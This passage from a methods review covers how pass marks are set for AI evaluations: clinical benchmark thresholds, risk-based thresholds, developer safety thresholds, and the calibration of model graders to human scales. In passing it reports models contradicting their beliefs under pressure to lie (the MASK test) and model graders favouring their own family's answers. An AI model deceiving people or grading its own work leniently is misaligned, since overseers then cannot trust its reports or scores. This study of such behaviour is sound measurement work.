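In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) based their threshold on physicians' performance on the same kind of task. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases from 36 specialties, each with 30 criteria that an answer either meets or does not. They drew 285 cases at random, asked physicians from top-tier hospitals to write answers, and had a separate group of physicians mark them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, and the middle half met between 6 and 14. Zheng and colleagues rounded the average to 10 to set the threshold.

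An AI system's answer gets no credit below the threshold and increasing credit from there on. With N criteria and a threshold of k:

credit for one answer = max(0, criteria met − k + 1) ÷ (N − k + 1)

With 30 criteria and a threshold of 10, an answer's credit is max(0, criteria met − 9) ÷ 21. An answer that meets 9 criteria gets 0%, one that meets 10 gets 4.8%, one that meets 15 gets 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 gets 100%. The benchmark score is the average credit over all cases, so it is not a pass rate.

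The eleven models tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% on the benchmark. The scoring formula would produce a gap of this size even if every answer reached the threshold. GPT-5.2, for example, met 52.1% of the criteria, an average of 15.63 per case. If it had met exactly that many in every case, all its answers would have reached the threshold and its score would have been (15.63 − 9) ÷ 21, or 31.6%, close to its actual score of 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues see the gap as a sign that many answers meet scattered criteria without reaching the threshold, but counts of the answers are better evidence of this. Of the 27,500 answers, 2,608 narrowly missed the threshold by meeting eight or nine criteria, and in 160 of the 2,500 cases no model reached it.

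The paper presents the threshold as following two established methods, contrasting groups and borderline groups. In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort performances into acceptable and unacceptable, and the pass mark is the score that best separates the two groups. Both methods depend on someone judging whether real performances are good enough. Zheng and colleagues averaged all the physicians' answers without sorting them, so their threshold represents a typical physician's answer rather than a barely acceptable one.

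The difference is large in practice. The median physician answer met 9 criteria, so a pass mark of 10 would have given no credit to at least 143 of the 285 answers. Either half the answers from physicians at leading hospitals were unacceptable, or 10 is the wrong minimum standard. It is also unclear which physicians the average describes, since 80 of the 135 who wrote or marked the answers were residents. The markers could also have given an overall judgement of each answer, which would have been enough to use either of the two methods.

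An answer can reach the threshold by meeting any ten criteria, although Zheng and colleagues also call the threshold conjunctive in spirit. It can therefore miss every criterion about emergencies and still reach the threshold. In roughly half the cases, an answer could do so by meeting only general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers. However, only about 1% of the answers that reached the threshold met no criterion specific to the case.

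The threshold and the AI systems' scores also come from different markers. Physicians marked the physicians' answers, but GPT-5.1 marks the AI systems' answers, and it is stricter. On the same AI answers, it counted 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians counted 51.0% and 54.3%. By simple proportion, an answer that physicians credit with 10 criteria would get about 7 from GPT-5.1 and fail. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept GPT-5.1 out of the calibration so that it could not influence the threshold, and they regard its strictness as making the scores conservative. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves the threshold and the scores on different scales.

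The choice of cases also introduced bias. Before the team settled on the final set, experts marked answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the team removed cases with scores above 50%. It did not remove cases that physicians found easy. Removing the cases that models handled well keeps the benchmark difficult for a while, but an examining body that dropped every station on which last year's candidates did well could hardly treat the new pass rate as a measure of competence.

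Even so, every model met a larger share of the criteria than the physicians, who met 34%. The physicians may have lost marks by leaving obvious things unsaid, since the rubric gives marks for whatever an answer spells out. If so, the threshold measures thoroughness in writing more than clinical competence.

The models can be ranked without the threshold. The plain percentage of criteria met gives exactly the same order, and setting the threshold anywhere from 6 to 16 hardly changes it. The threshold would be needed only to show which answers are good enough, and Zheng and colleagues decline to use it that way. They describe their score as "not a clinical deployment pass/fail rule", and the threshold as an anchor for what physicians make explicit.

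### Pass marks calculated from an acceptable error rate

The last approach starts from the harm that people are willing to risk. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, December 2024) adapts it from risk management in finance. The people responsible for an AI system first decide how many errors they can accept. If they can tolerate made-up claims in 5% of answers, the required confidence level is 95%. They then collect answers labelled by humans as truthful or made up, and look for the score that gives this confidence level. Sarmah and colleagues leave open how to measure risk tolerance, the step that requires the most judgement.

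They tried the idea on 7,703 labelled answers with three software libraries, each of which uses a language model to score from 0 to 1 how well the source text supports an answer. One of their methods is to look for a pass mark that lets through a chosen share of the truthful answers.

| Truthful answers that should pass | UpTrain | DeepEval | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
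| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 0, every answer passes, including the made-up ones. The pass mark is this low because the libraries give some truthful answers the lowest possible score. The pass mark also depends on the method. A different calculation gave RAGAS a pass mark of 0.13 at the 80% level instead of 0.67.

A more serious problem is that this method limits how many truthful answers fail, so a higher confidence level makes the pass mark more lenient. A cautious bank or hospital would instead want to limit how many made-up answers pass. Sarmah and colleagues describe another method that does this, and anyone who follows their procedure needs to check which of the two errors the chosen "95%" refers to.

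Some later work applies the threshold to the grader's confidence instead of the answer's quality. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model grader gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web for more evidence, and if its uncertainty is still too high, a person reviews the case. The researchers use human labels to set the uncertainty threshold so that the share of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen limit. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) does much the same for graders that compare two answers.

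*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets out a calculation of this kind. A threshold is acceptable if:

observed error rate + √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false, and n is the number of labelled cases that clear the threshold. The calculation starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the condition fails. Suppose α is 10% and δ is 5%. With 1,000 labelled cases, the square root adds 4.3 percentage points, so the observed error rate can be at most 5.7%. With 200 cases, it adds 9.6 points, so even one error is too many. With fewer than 185, no threshold can meet the condition, even with no errors.

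The guarantee also requires that new cases could have been drawn from the same pool as the labelled ones. If a new version of the system makes different mistakes, someone has to label a new set of answers.

These methods address how often a decision will be wrong, which the other sources of pass marks mostly do not. They are also closer to the contrasting-groups method than *ClinConsensus* is, because people sort real answers and the calculation then finds the score that separates them. But people already apply a standard when they label the answers. Labelling is fairly easy when the only issue is whether a source supports a claim. For a treatment plan that meets 45 of 48 criteria, someone still has to decide whether it is good enough, whatever the values of α and δ.

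### Thresholds in developers' safety reports

AI developers also use thresholds in their safety reports, but there a high score is often a reason for precautions, as on tests of dangerous knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores with human baselines. The model scored 54% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where people scored 22%, and 66% on interpreting figures from biology papers, where people scored 77%. xAI reports that it added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge "in response to these results".

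xAI therefore based a decision on the scores, but it does not name a score below which it would have left the filters out. The human baselines are an informal reference point. The company acknowledges that they probably understate what specialists can do, which errs on the side of caution because a low baseline is easier for a model to exceed. The comparison is not very careful, though, since the text puts the model below people on problems about genetic cloning, while the accompanying table shows 67% for the model and 60% for people.

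xAI (2025) had already announced explicit "quantitative thresholds" in a risk management framework in August 2025. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and show a dishonesty rate below 0.5 on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when under pressure to lie. Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, with rates of 0.43 and 0.27 in the 2026 system card, would both meet the MASK limit.

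The post calls these thresholds "near-meaningless", because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe. A pass mark also has little effect if the organisation can explain away a fail afterwards. The post criticises the developer of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, for playing down its MASK results by pointing to its intended use, although the limit made no exception for coding models.

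In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) still refers to thresholds and safety margins, but the passages on accepting risk contain no numbers. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were. This is probably more candid than setting a precise limit that nobody can justify, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has followed the framework.

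Google uses an alert threshold as well as a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, that model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The gap between the two works like the safety margin that some medical examining bodies add to a pass mark, and its size needs the same kind of justification. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be challenging.

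## Whether a model grader's scale can hold a pass mark

A pass mark works only if a score means the same thing whoever gives it. In *ClinConsensus*, the model grader was much stricter than the physicians, so its scores did not mean the same as theirs. People who choose a model grader usually check how well its scores correlate with human scores, or how often it prefers the same answer as a human when comparing two. A grader that is too strict or too lenient can do perfectly on both checks and still pass the wrong share of answers.

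### Right order, wrong share

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more is acceptable. A model grader rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table adds two more invented graders.

| Summary | Worker | Grader 1 (four points lower) | Grader 2 (stretched) | Grader 3 (bunched) |
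|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Accepted | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

No grader ranks a worse summary above a better one, although grader 3 gives some summaries the same rating. Grader 1 subtracts four points from the worker's ratings, and grader 2 doubles each summary's distance from the top of the scale. Grader 3 has the same average rating as the worker but accepts one more summary, because its ratings cluster at and just above the pass mark.

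If a grader's score equals a × the worker's score + b, with a above zero, its pass mark can be converted to the worker's scale:

equivalent pass mark = (pass mark − b) ÷ a

Keeping the pass mark at 7 while changing the grader changes the standard. For grader 1, a is 1 and b is −4, so a pass mark of 7 is equivalent to 11 on the worker's scale, which no summary can reach. For grader 2, a is 2 and b is −9, so the same pass mark is equivalent to 8.

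Model graders can rank systems similarly but pass very different shares of their answers. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same answers by 12 AI systems to German law cases. Five of the graders ranked the systems almost exactly as the main grader did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But with the pass mark at 50 out of 100, which follows the convention in German state examinations, the strictest grader passed 58% of the answers and the most lenient 88%. Nagl and colleagues then adjusted each grader's scores to remove its average difference from human reviewers, who had marked a sample of solutions blind. This narrowed the range of pass rates to 46–62%.

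### Thirty-three graders compared with workers

Lyu and Thompson tested graders on a much larger dataset, 45,796 ratings from an existing survey. US workers had rated AI answers to tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. A rating of 1 meant the answer needed complete rework, 7 meant it was minimally sufficient without edits, and 9 meant it was of superior quality. Each rating is a single overall judgement, so it is closer to an examiner's global grade than to an item score.

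They compared 33 grader configurations on 4,501 of these ratings. The configurations came from six model families and differed in prompts, training and whether they marked answers one at a time or in groups. When a worker had rated two answers to the same task differently, the median configuration agreed with the worker on which was better 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical model trained on other workers' ratings, using only the words in each answer, reached 64%.

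The graders' levels differed far more than their ability to order the answers, as these five configurations show.

| Grader | Pairs in the right order | Average rating minus workers' | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, answers marked in groups | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answers marked singly | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, answers marked singly | 59.6% | +1.21 | about 90% |
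| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Workers | | 0 | 61.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned Qwen that grades each answer on its own rank answers equally well, but one accepts almost nothing and the other accepts almost everything. Llama gives nearly every answer an 8. Of the 33 configurations, 29 were stricter than the workers on average.

GPT-OSS-120B has the smallest average bias, yet it accepts 17.3 percentage points too many answers. Its ratings are less spread out than the workers' and bunch near the pass mark, as grader 3's do. Checking the average bias is therefore not enough either. Lyu and Thompson also repeatedly chose a grader using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The average error in the share accepted was 10.5 points when they chose the grader that ordered answers best, 17.3 when they chose the one with the smallest average bias, and 5.8 when they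 chose directly by the share accepted.

The two Qwen rows come from the same fine-tuned model. When it marked several answers together, after seeing a worked example, it ordered them better but agreed less with workers about which tasks had the better answers on average. Most of the variation in its ratings then reflected an answer's rank within its group, which is close to a relative standard. Grouping may not have caused the loss of agreement, because the researchers changed the example and the form of the reply at the same time, and saw a clear loss only in this one fine-tuned line of models.

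Only one worker rated each answer, which is the study's main limitation. When a grader and a worker disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong. Random errors in the workers' ratings would mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, so they cannot explain a bias of −3.23. But they can change the share of ratings that reach 7, and they make every grader look worse at predicting individual ratings.

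### What calibration can repair

A grader's severity can be quite stable. On a second set of tasks and workers, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same bias as before (−1.41), and GPT-5.4-mini's bias changed from −2.50 to −2.49. A stable bias can be corrected by calibration, which uses answers that people have already marked, called anchors, to convert a grader's scores to the human scale.

Lyu and Thompson calibrated each grader to predict the average worker rating, which removed nearly all of the average bias. But when they applied the pass mark of 7 to the calibrated scores, the median error in the share accepted was still 10.7 points, down from 24.0 before calibration.

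Suppose a grader gives ten answers a 5, and workers rate six of them 8 and four of them 5. The average worker rating is 6.8, so calibration changes all ten scores to 6.8. All ten answers then fail, although the workers accepted six.

The researchers also calibrated the graders to predict the probability that a worker would accept an answer. In the example, each of the ten answers would get 60%, which gives the correct total of six. Across all the answers, the error in the share accepted fell to 0.1 points or less. But assigning every answer 61%, about the share that workers accept, did just as well, and that can be done without reading the answers. An accurate share therefore doesn't establish which answers deserve to pass. Even the best calibrated grader accounted for only 8.5% of the variance in individual worker ratings.

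Calibration generally does not change how a grader ranks answers. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets. Fourteen significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. The best method overall matched percentiles, replacing a grader's 30th-percentile score with the 30th-percentile human score, for example. This would correct grader 1 perfectly by turning 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 back into 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, but it cannot fix the order when a grader ranks answers wrongly.

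### Essay graders, a pass mark of 600 and new model versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested model graders the way psychometricians test human examiners. The study used twelve models from four providers and 2,377 student essays, and each model marked each essay it was given three times. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, and one model became unavailable before it could mark them.

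On the ENEM essays, the most lenient model grader averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The graders' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation showed almost nothing of these differences. Human examiners also differ in severity, but two trained raters of the English essays differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, compared with a spread of 15–33% among the models.

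Sunkavalli then applied a pass mark of 600 to the ENEM essays. Nova Lite, a cheap Amazon model, averaged 148 points below the human scores, and 56% of all essays were false fails, meaning that they passed on the human score but failed on the grader's. A false pass is the reverse. The next table shows how three calibration methods affected both errors, as shares of all essays. Each method used 100 anchor essays and was tested on others.

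| Calibration | Typical error, average of all graders | False fails, Nova Lite | False passes, Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Correct the average difference | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Fit a straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Match percentiles | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Correcting the average difference more than halves the number of wrong decisions, but 26% of essays still get a wrong decision. The correction replaces some false fails with false passes, because it raises every score by the same amount, including the scores of essays that Nova Lite had already overrated.

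The graders' weak correlations limit what calibration can achieve. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average score would produce a typical error of 180. With a correlation of r, the best possible straight line reduces this to:

smallest typical error = 180 × √(1 − r²)

With r at 0.52, the result is 154, the same figure as Sunkavalli's straight-line calibration. More anchors would not reduce it much. The remainder is disagreement about which essays are better, and some of that is probably due to the human scores, which came from practice platforms that don't document who marked each essay or how many people did.

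A single correction also works only if a grader is equally strict with weak and strong work. In two of the four sets of English essays, the graders were relatively harsher on better essays. They showed no such pattern in the third set and were relatively harsher on weaker essays in the fourth. A correction that is right on average can therefore be wrong at the pass mark.

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. Severity changed in every pair.

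| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' average score fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. In Sunkavalli's test, calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced this false decline to almost nothing on average, though the typical error in any one case was 6.6 points. All the models ran on Amazon's platform, so some of the changes may come from how Amazon runs the models rather than from the models.

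### Whether one impression colours every sub-score

A rubric with several parts is useful only if the grader judges the parts separately. Halo is the tendency of one overall impression to influence all the sub-scores. It matters for conjunctive rules, which require a pass on every part, because a favourable overall impression may lead the grader to pass the one part on which the answer should have failed.

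Models showed less halo than trained people when both were compared on the same English essays and rubrics. Halo here means correlation between sub-scores that real differences in quality cannot explain. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli's earlier, planned comparison had suggested the opposite, but in that comparison the models had marked Portuguese essays and the people had marked English ones, using different rubrics.

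Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The halo measured for the same people varied greatly with the method of calculation, and Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result. However the question is resolved, scoring each part in a separate call is a promising remedy, since it roughly halved the median halo of six cheap models, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Dividing the error among prompts, models and runs

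An evaluator could average the scores of several graders to avoid depending on one. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, helps evaluators decide what to average. It divides the variance in scores into real differences between the answers and separate sources of error, such as the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and chance variation between runs.

Kishore (2026) explains the method in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated data. In the simulation, three models mark 120 answers with four versions of a prompt, five times each. The variances below are illustrative, not estimates for real models.

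| Source | Variance | Disturbs a ranking? | Disturbs a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between answers | 1.089 | No | No |
| Prompts and models that rank answers differently | 0.278 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and models that are stricter overall | 0.139 | No | Yes |
| Chance variation between runs | 0.108 | Yes | Yes |

The reliability of one score is the real variance divided by the real variance plus the relevant errors:

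for a ranking: 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.74

for a pass mark: 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.139 + 0.108) = 0.67

The second coefficient is Φ, the kind Kassab and colleagues used for Angoff panels. In Kishore's example, running the same prompt and model five times raises Φ only from 0.67 to 0.71, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.84. Many evaluators would instead report how well repeated runs of one prompt and model agree. That agreement is 0.93 in the example, because a prompt or model that misjudges an answer does so on every run.

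Real graders show the same gap between ranking and level. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 earnings calls by 501 companies on 13 measures, such as optimism and clarity. Differences between the calls accounted for 34% of the variance, differences in the models' overall levels for 33%, and the rest came mainly from models responding differently to particular calls. Averaging all seven models gave reliable rankings on ten of the measures but reliable levels on only five. The models agreed least on a measure with an explicit counting rule, so a precise rubric does not guarantee consistent marking.

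Scores in safety evaluations can also depend on the grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 AI responses to test prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score, while prompt wording and repeated runs each accounted for less than 0.5% on their own.

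*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that adding tasks doesn't remove a grader's severity. It recommends rotating several graders across the tasks, which cancels their average differences from one another at no extra cost. Rotation cannot cancel a bias the graders share, and correcting that requires human marks. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve graders were stricter than the human scores, and the average of all twelve would still be 88 points too low.

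### Linking a grader to the human scale

Together, these findings support a procedure for transferring a pass mark from human markers to a model grader, although none of the papers tests the whole procedure. The evaluator first collects anchor answers similar to those under test, including many near the pass mark, and has at least two qualified people mark each one independently. Relying on a single marker is risky because markers can disagree widely. In Nagl and colleagues' study, the highest and lowest marks from three blind reviewers for the same solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

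The grader then marks the anchors with the exact model version, prompt and settings that it will use in the evaluation. The average difference between its marks and the human marks links the two scales. For Nova Lite, the evaluator could add 148 points to every score or, equivalently, lower the grader's pass mark from 600 to 452. If the grader's severity varies with quality, the evaluator should use the difference near the pass mark. In that case, the evaluator should select anchors near the pass mark by one person's marks and measure the difference from another person's, because chance errors in the marks used for selection would otherwise distort the result.

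Sunkavalli got most of the available improvement with only ten anchors. The typical error was 167 points, compared with 162 for 30 anchors and 160 for 100. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. That analysis estimated both a shift and a stretch for each rubric, which takes more data than estimating a shift alone. Sunkavalli's recommendation of 30 to 100 anchors seems a reasonable starting point, but matching percentiles probably needs more.

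The evaluator can test the link on a further set of human-marked answers that were not used in the calibration. The evaluator should report three results separately: how often the grader orders answers correctly, how far its average mark is from the human average, and what share of answers it passes at the pass mark and at nearby marks. The third result should include false passes and false fails, because they can cancel out and make the share look right. Lyu and Thompson also recommend comparing the grader with simple baselines, such as a constant prediction, to show when it adds little information.

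Each new version of the grader needs a new link to the human scale. Marking 20 anchors with both versions would usually have detected four of the five changes that Sunkavalli observed, but detecting the 19-point change would have taken about 100. The evaluator should keep the anchors and their human marks in case the old grader becomes unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study. A replacement can then be linked to the human scale by marking the same anchors, which would not be possible with the old grader's scores alone.

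## Borderline regression with a model as examiner

Linking a grader to human marks only transfers a pass mark that people have already set. Borderline regression could set one directly on the model grader's own scale, because it needs only an item score and a separate overall grade for each performance. Nobody appears to have published a pass mark set this way, either for AI outputs or for student OSCEs marked by a model.

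Research on model-marked OSCEs has mostly measured agreement with human examiners. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024) had models mark 2,027 recorded examinations on a single item, whether the student summarised the patient's history. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement with the human graders was 0.42 for the 2019 recordings and 0.88 for those from 2022. Agreement rose sharply between 2020 and 2021 for every model they compared across the years, so the human marking had probably changed.

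In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (2026), 92 students had median scores of 93 out of 100 from a model and 94 from faculty. Almost no students were near borderline, so a regression line would have to extend far beyond the data. Of the studies in which models help set a pass mark, Kassab and colleagues' Angoff panel is still the closest to this method, but its models judged questions, not performances. How borderline regression would behave with a model as examiner therefore has to be worked out from algebra, invented examples and evidence about the separate parts.

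### What counts as a candidate

| In an OSCE | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Station and mark sheet | Task and rubric |
| Candidate | AI system, with its version and settings |
| Performance at the station | One answer |
| Item score | Percentage of criteria met, according to a model grader |
| Global grade | One overall judgement of the answer, by an expert or a model |

The overall grade needs a plain meaning. In the South African family medicine OSCE that Rangiah describes, examiners choose from "clearly a family physician", "borderline/not sure" and "clearly not a family physician". For a clinical answer, the equivalent might be whether a doctor could safely act on it without rewriting it.

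An AI system can attempt the same task a hundred times, so it matters whether each point on the plot represents a system or a single attempt. The distinction hardly matters in an OSCE, where each candidate visits a station once. If each point is a system, the regression has very few points. In Huang, Choudhary and colleagues' study of surgical cases, the six systems' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 meant safe but incomplete. If 2 is the borderline grade, the regression line would have to extend below all six points to reach it. Graders' disagreements about which systems were better accounted for 36% of the variation in grades, compared with 11% for differences between the systems.

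Treating each answer as a candidate seems to solve the shortage. Twenty systems that attempt a task five times each produce 100 answers. But a system that misunderstands the task will probably do so on all five attempts. For an average, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number from each system, and r is the correlation between answers from the same system. If r is 0.6, the 100 answers give about as much information as 29 independent ones. More attempts by the same systems would add little, so the evaluator needs more systems.

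To see how much the pass mark depends on the choice of systems, the evaluator can resample whole systems, much as Homer's team resampled students. Resampling individual answers would make the pass mark look far too precise. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a statistical model with separate terms for systems and tasks. The US standards agency NIST used models of this general type to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions.

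An evaluator could also pool the answers to every task and fit one line. This would give thousands of points, but every task would have the same pass mark, however easy or demanding its rubric. Fitting a separate line for each task avoids this but makes each pass mark much less precise. In an OSCE, the errors in 18 station pass marks partly cancel out in the total. *DAYJOB* passes or fails each answer on its own, so nothing would offset the error in a task's pass mark.

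### Who marks the rubric and who grades

The most cautious approach is to have experts give the overall grades and a model mark the rubric. Human judgement then still sets the standard, and the model does the part it is probably best at. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* (2026) cites a study of 168 students' clinical notes in which ChatGPT scored 1% of rubric items incorrectly, compared with 7.2% for the actors who played the patients.

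This arrangement also protects against a model that marks every answer too low by the same amount. The pass mark falls by that amount too, so the same answers pass, as they would with a severe human examiner. *ClinConsensus* lacks this protection because its threshold comes from physicians' marks and its scores come from a stricter model.

The experts' errors should be largely independent of the model's if the experts do not see the rubric marks. Some errors will still be shared, since both may overrate a polished answer or miss the same hidden fault. But independent errors flatten the regression line, and experts make many of them. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, had two people with medical expertise rate the clinical reasoning of 21 German students from transcripts. Their agreement was only 0.45,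 where 1 is perfect. In Huang, Choudhary and colleagues' study, the three surgeons tended to rank the systems in opposing orders, so there is no usable estimate of their reliability.

Using one model for both jobs is cheaper. Quesmed's *We put our AI marker through an exam of its own* (2026) describes a commercial OSCE practice platform that does this. The AI examiner marks a list of criteria from the transcript, then gives an overall grade from 1 to 5 with the completed list as evidence. In the company's own pilot, four doctors and the AI examiner marked the same ten transcripts. The AI examiner was within one grade of a given doctor 88% of the time, compared with 87% for pairs of doctors.

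The AI examiner's checklist score and overall grade are not separate judgements. At a station on breaking bad news, it gave credit for a "warning shot" (preparing the patient for what is coming) in two of three runs. This was one of the station's key criteria, so the overall grade changed with it. By contrast, two of the doctors agreed on almost every criterion at another station but gave overall grades of 2 and 5, because they weighed a safety decision differently. Their grades therefore reflected something the checklist did not, although such disagreement is awkward for an examining body.

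In the remaining arrangement, one model scores the rubric and another gives the overall grade. Their errors may still be correlated, even if the models come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the same formula as for repeated answers, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 language questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

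Two models can make the same errors partly because they interpret the criteria in the same way. One criterion in Jung and colleagues' study was whether the student's questions pointed to specific causes of the symptoms. The model configurations marked it consistently with one another but not with the human markers. If the rubric marker and the overall grader misinterpret a criterion in the same way, using a different model for each does not make their errors independent.

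The models may also favour their own work. Five of the six models in Huang, Choudhary and colleagues' study gave their own answers higher grades than the other graders did, although the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). An evaluator can avoid this by not letting a model grade answers from models in its own family.

### One standard, two pass marks

Suppose experts grade answers to a clinical task and a model marks the same answers against a rubric out of 100. The borderline grade is 1. The true regression line has a slope of 20, and answers with a true grade of 1 score 50 on average, so the true pass mark is 50. The recorded grades have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, and their errors are unrelated to the item scores. For simplicity, grades can take any value.

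| | Strong systems | Weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean item score | 78 | 40 |
| Fitted slope | 12 | 12 |
| Pass mark from the fitted line | 78 − 12 × 1.4 = 61.2 | 40 + 12 × 0.5 = 46 |
| True pass mark | 50 | 50 |

The two pass marks are 15 points apart, even though the rubric, graders and standard are the same. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 17, then 17% of the strong systems' answers fail instead of 5%, and 36% of the weak systems' answers pass instead of 28%.

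The pass mark therefore depends on which systems supplied the answers. In this example, it rises by 8 points each time the average grade rises by one. An evaluator who refits the line each year with the latest systems would gradually raise the pass mark without anyone deciding to, and an answer that scored 58 could pass one year and fail the next. The pass mark would rise faster if the leading systems also became more alike, because the grades would then be less reliable.

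Medical schools have the same problem in principle, but their cohorts change slowly, whereas AI systems can improve by a whole grade between rounds of testing.

### One model giving both marks

Now let one model mark the rubric and give the overall grade. When it overrates an answer, it tends to do so in both marks. The covariance between the two errors steepens the line:

fitted slope = (true slope × variance of true grades + shared error covariance) ÷ variance of recorded grades

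In the example, this is (20 × 0.6 + shared error covariance) ÷ 1. The last column assumes that the item scores also contain their own random errors, with a variance of 60.

| Shared error covariance | Fitted slope | Pass mark, strong systems | Pass mark, weak systems | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 61.2 | 46 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 16 | 55.6 | 48 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 24 | 44.4 | 52 | 0.87 |

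With a covariance of 8, the two groups of systems give the same, correct pass mark, although the grades are as unreliable as before. With a covariance of 12, the line is too steep and the strong systems give a pass mark of 44.4, which passes answers that are not good enough. R² is 0.87 in both cases, so a good fit does not show that the pass mark is sound. The lowest R² in the table, 0.48, comes from the arrangement with fully independent errors, which many evaluators would regard as the most trustworthy.

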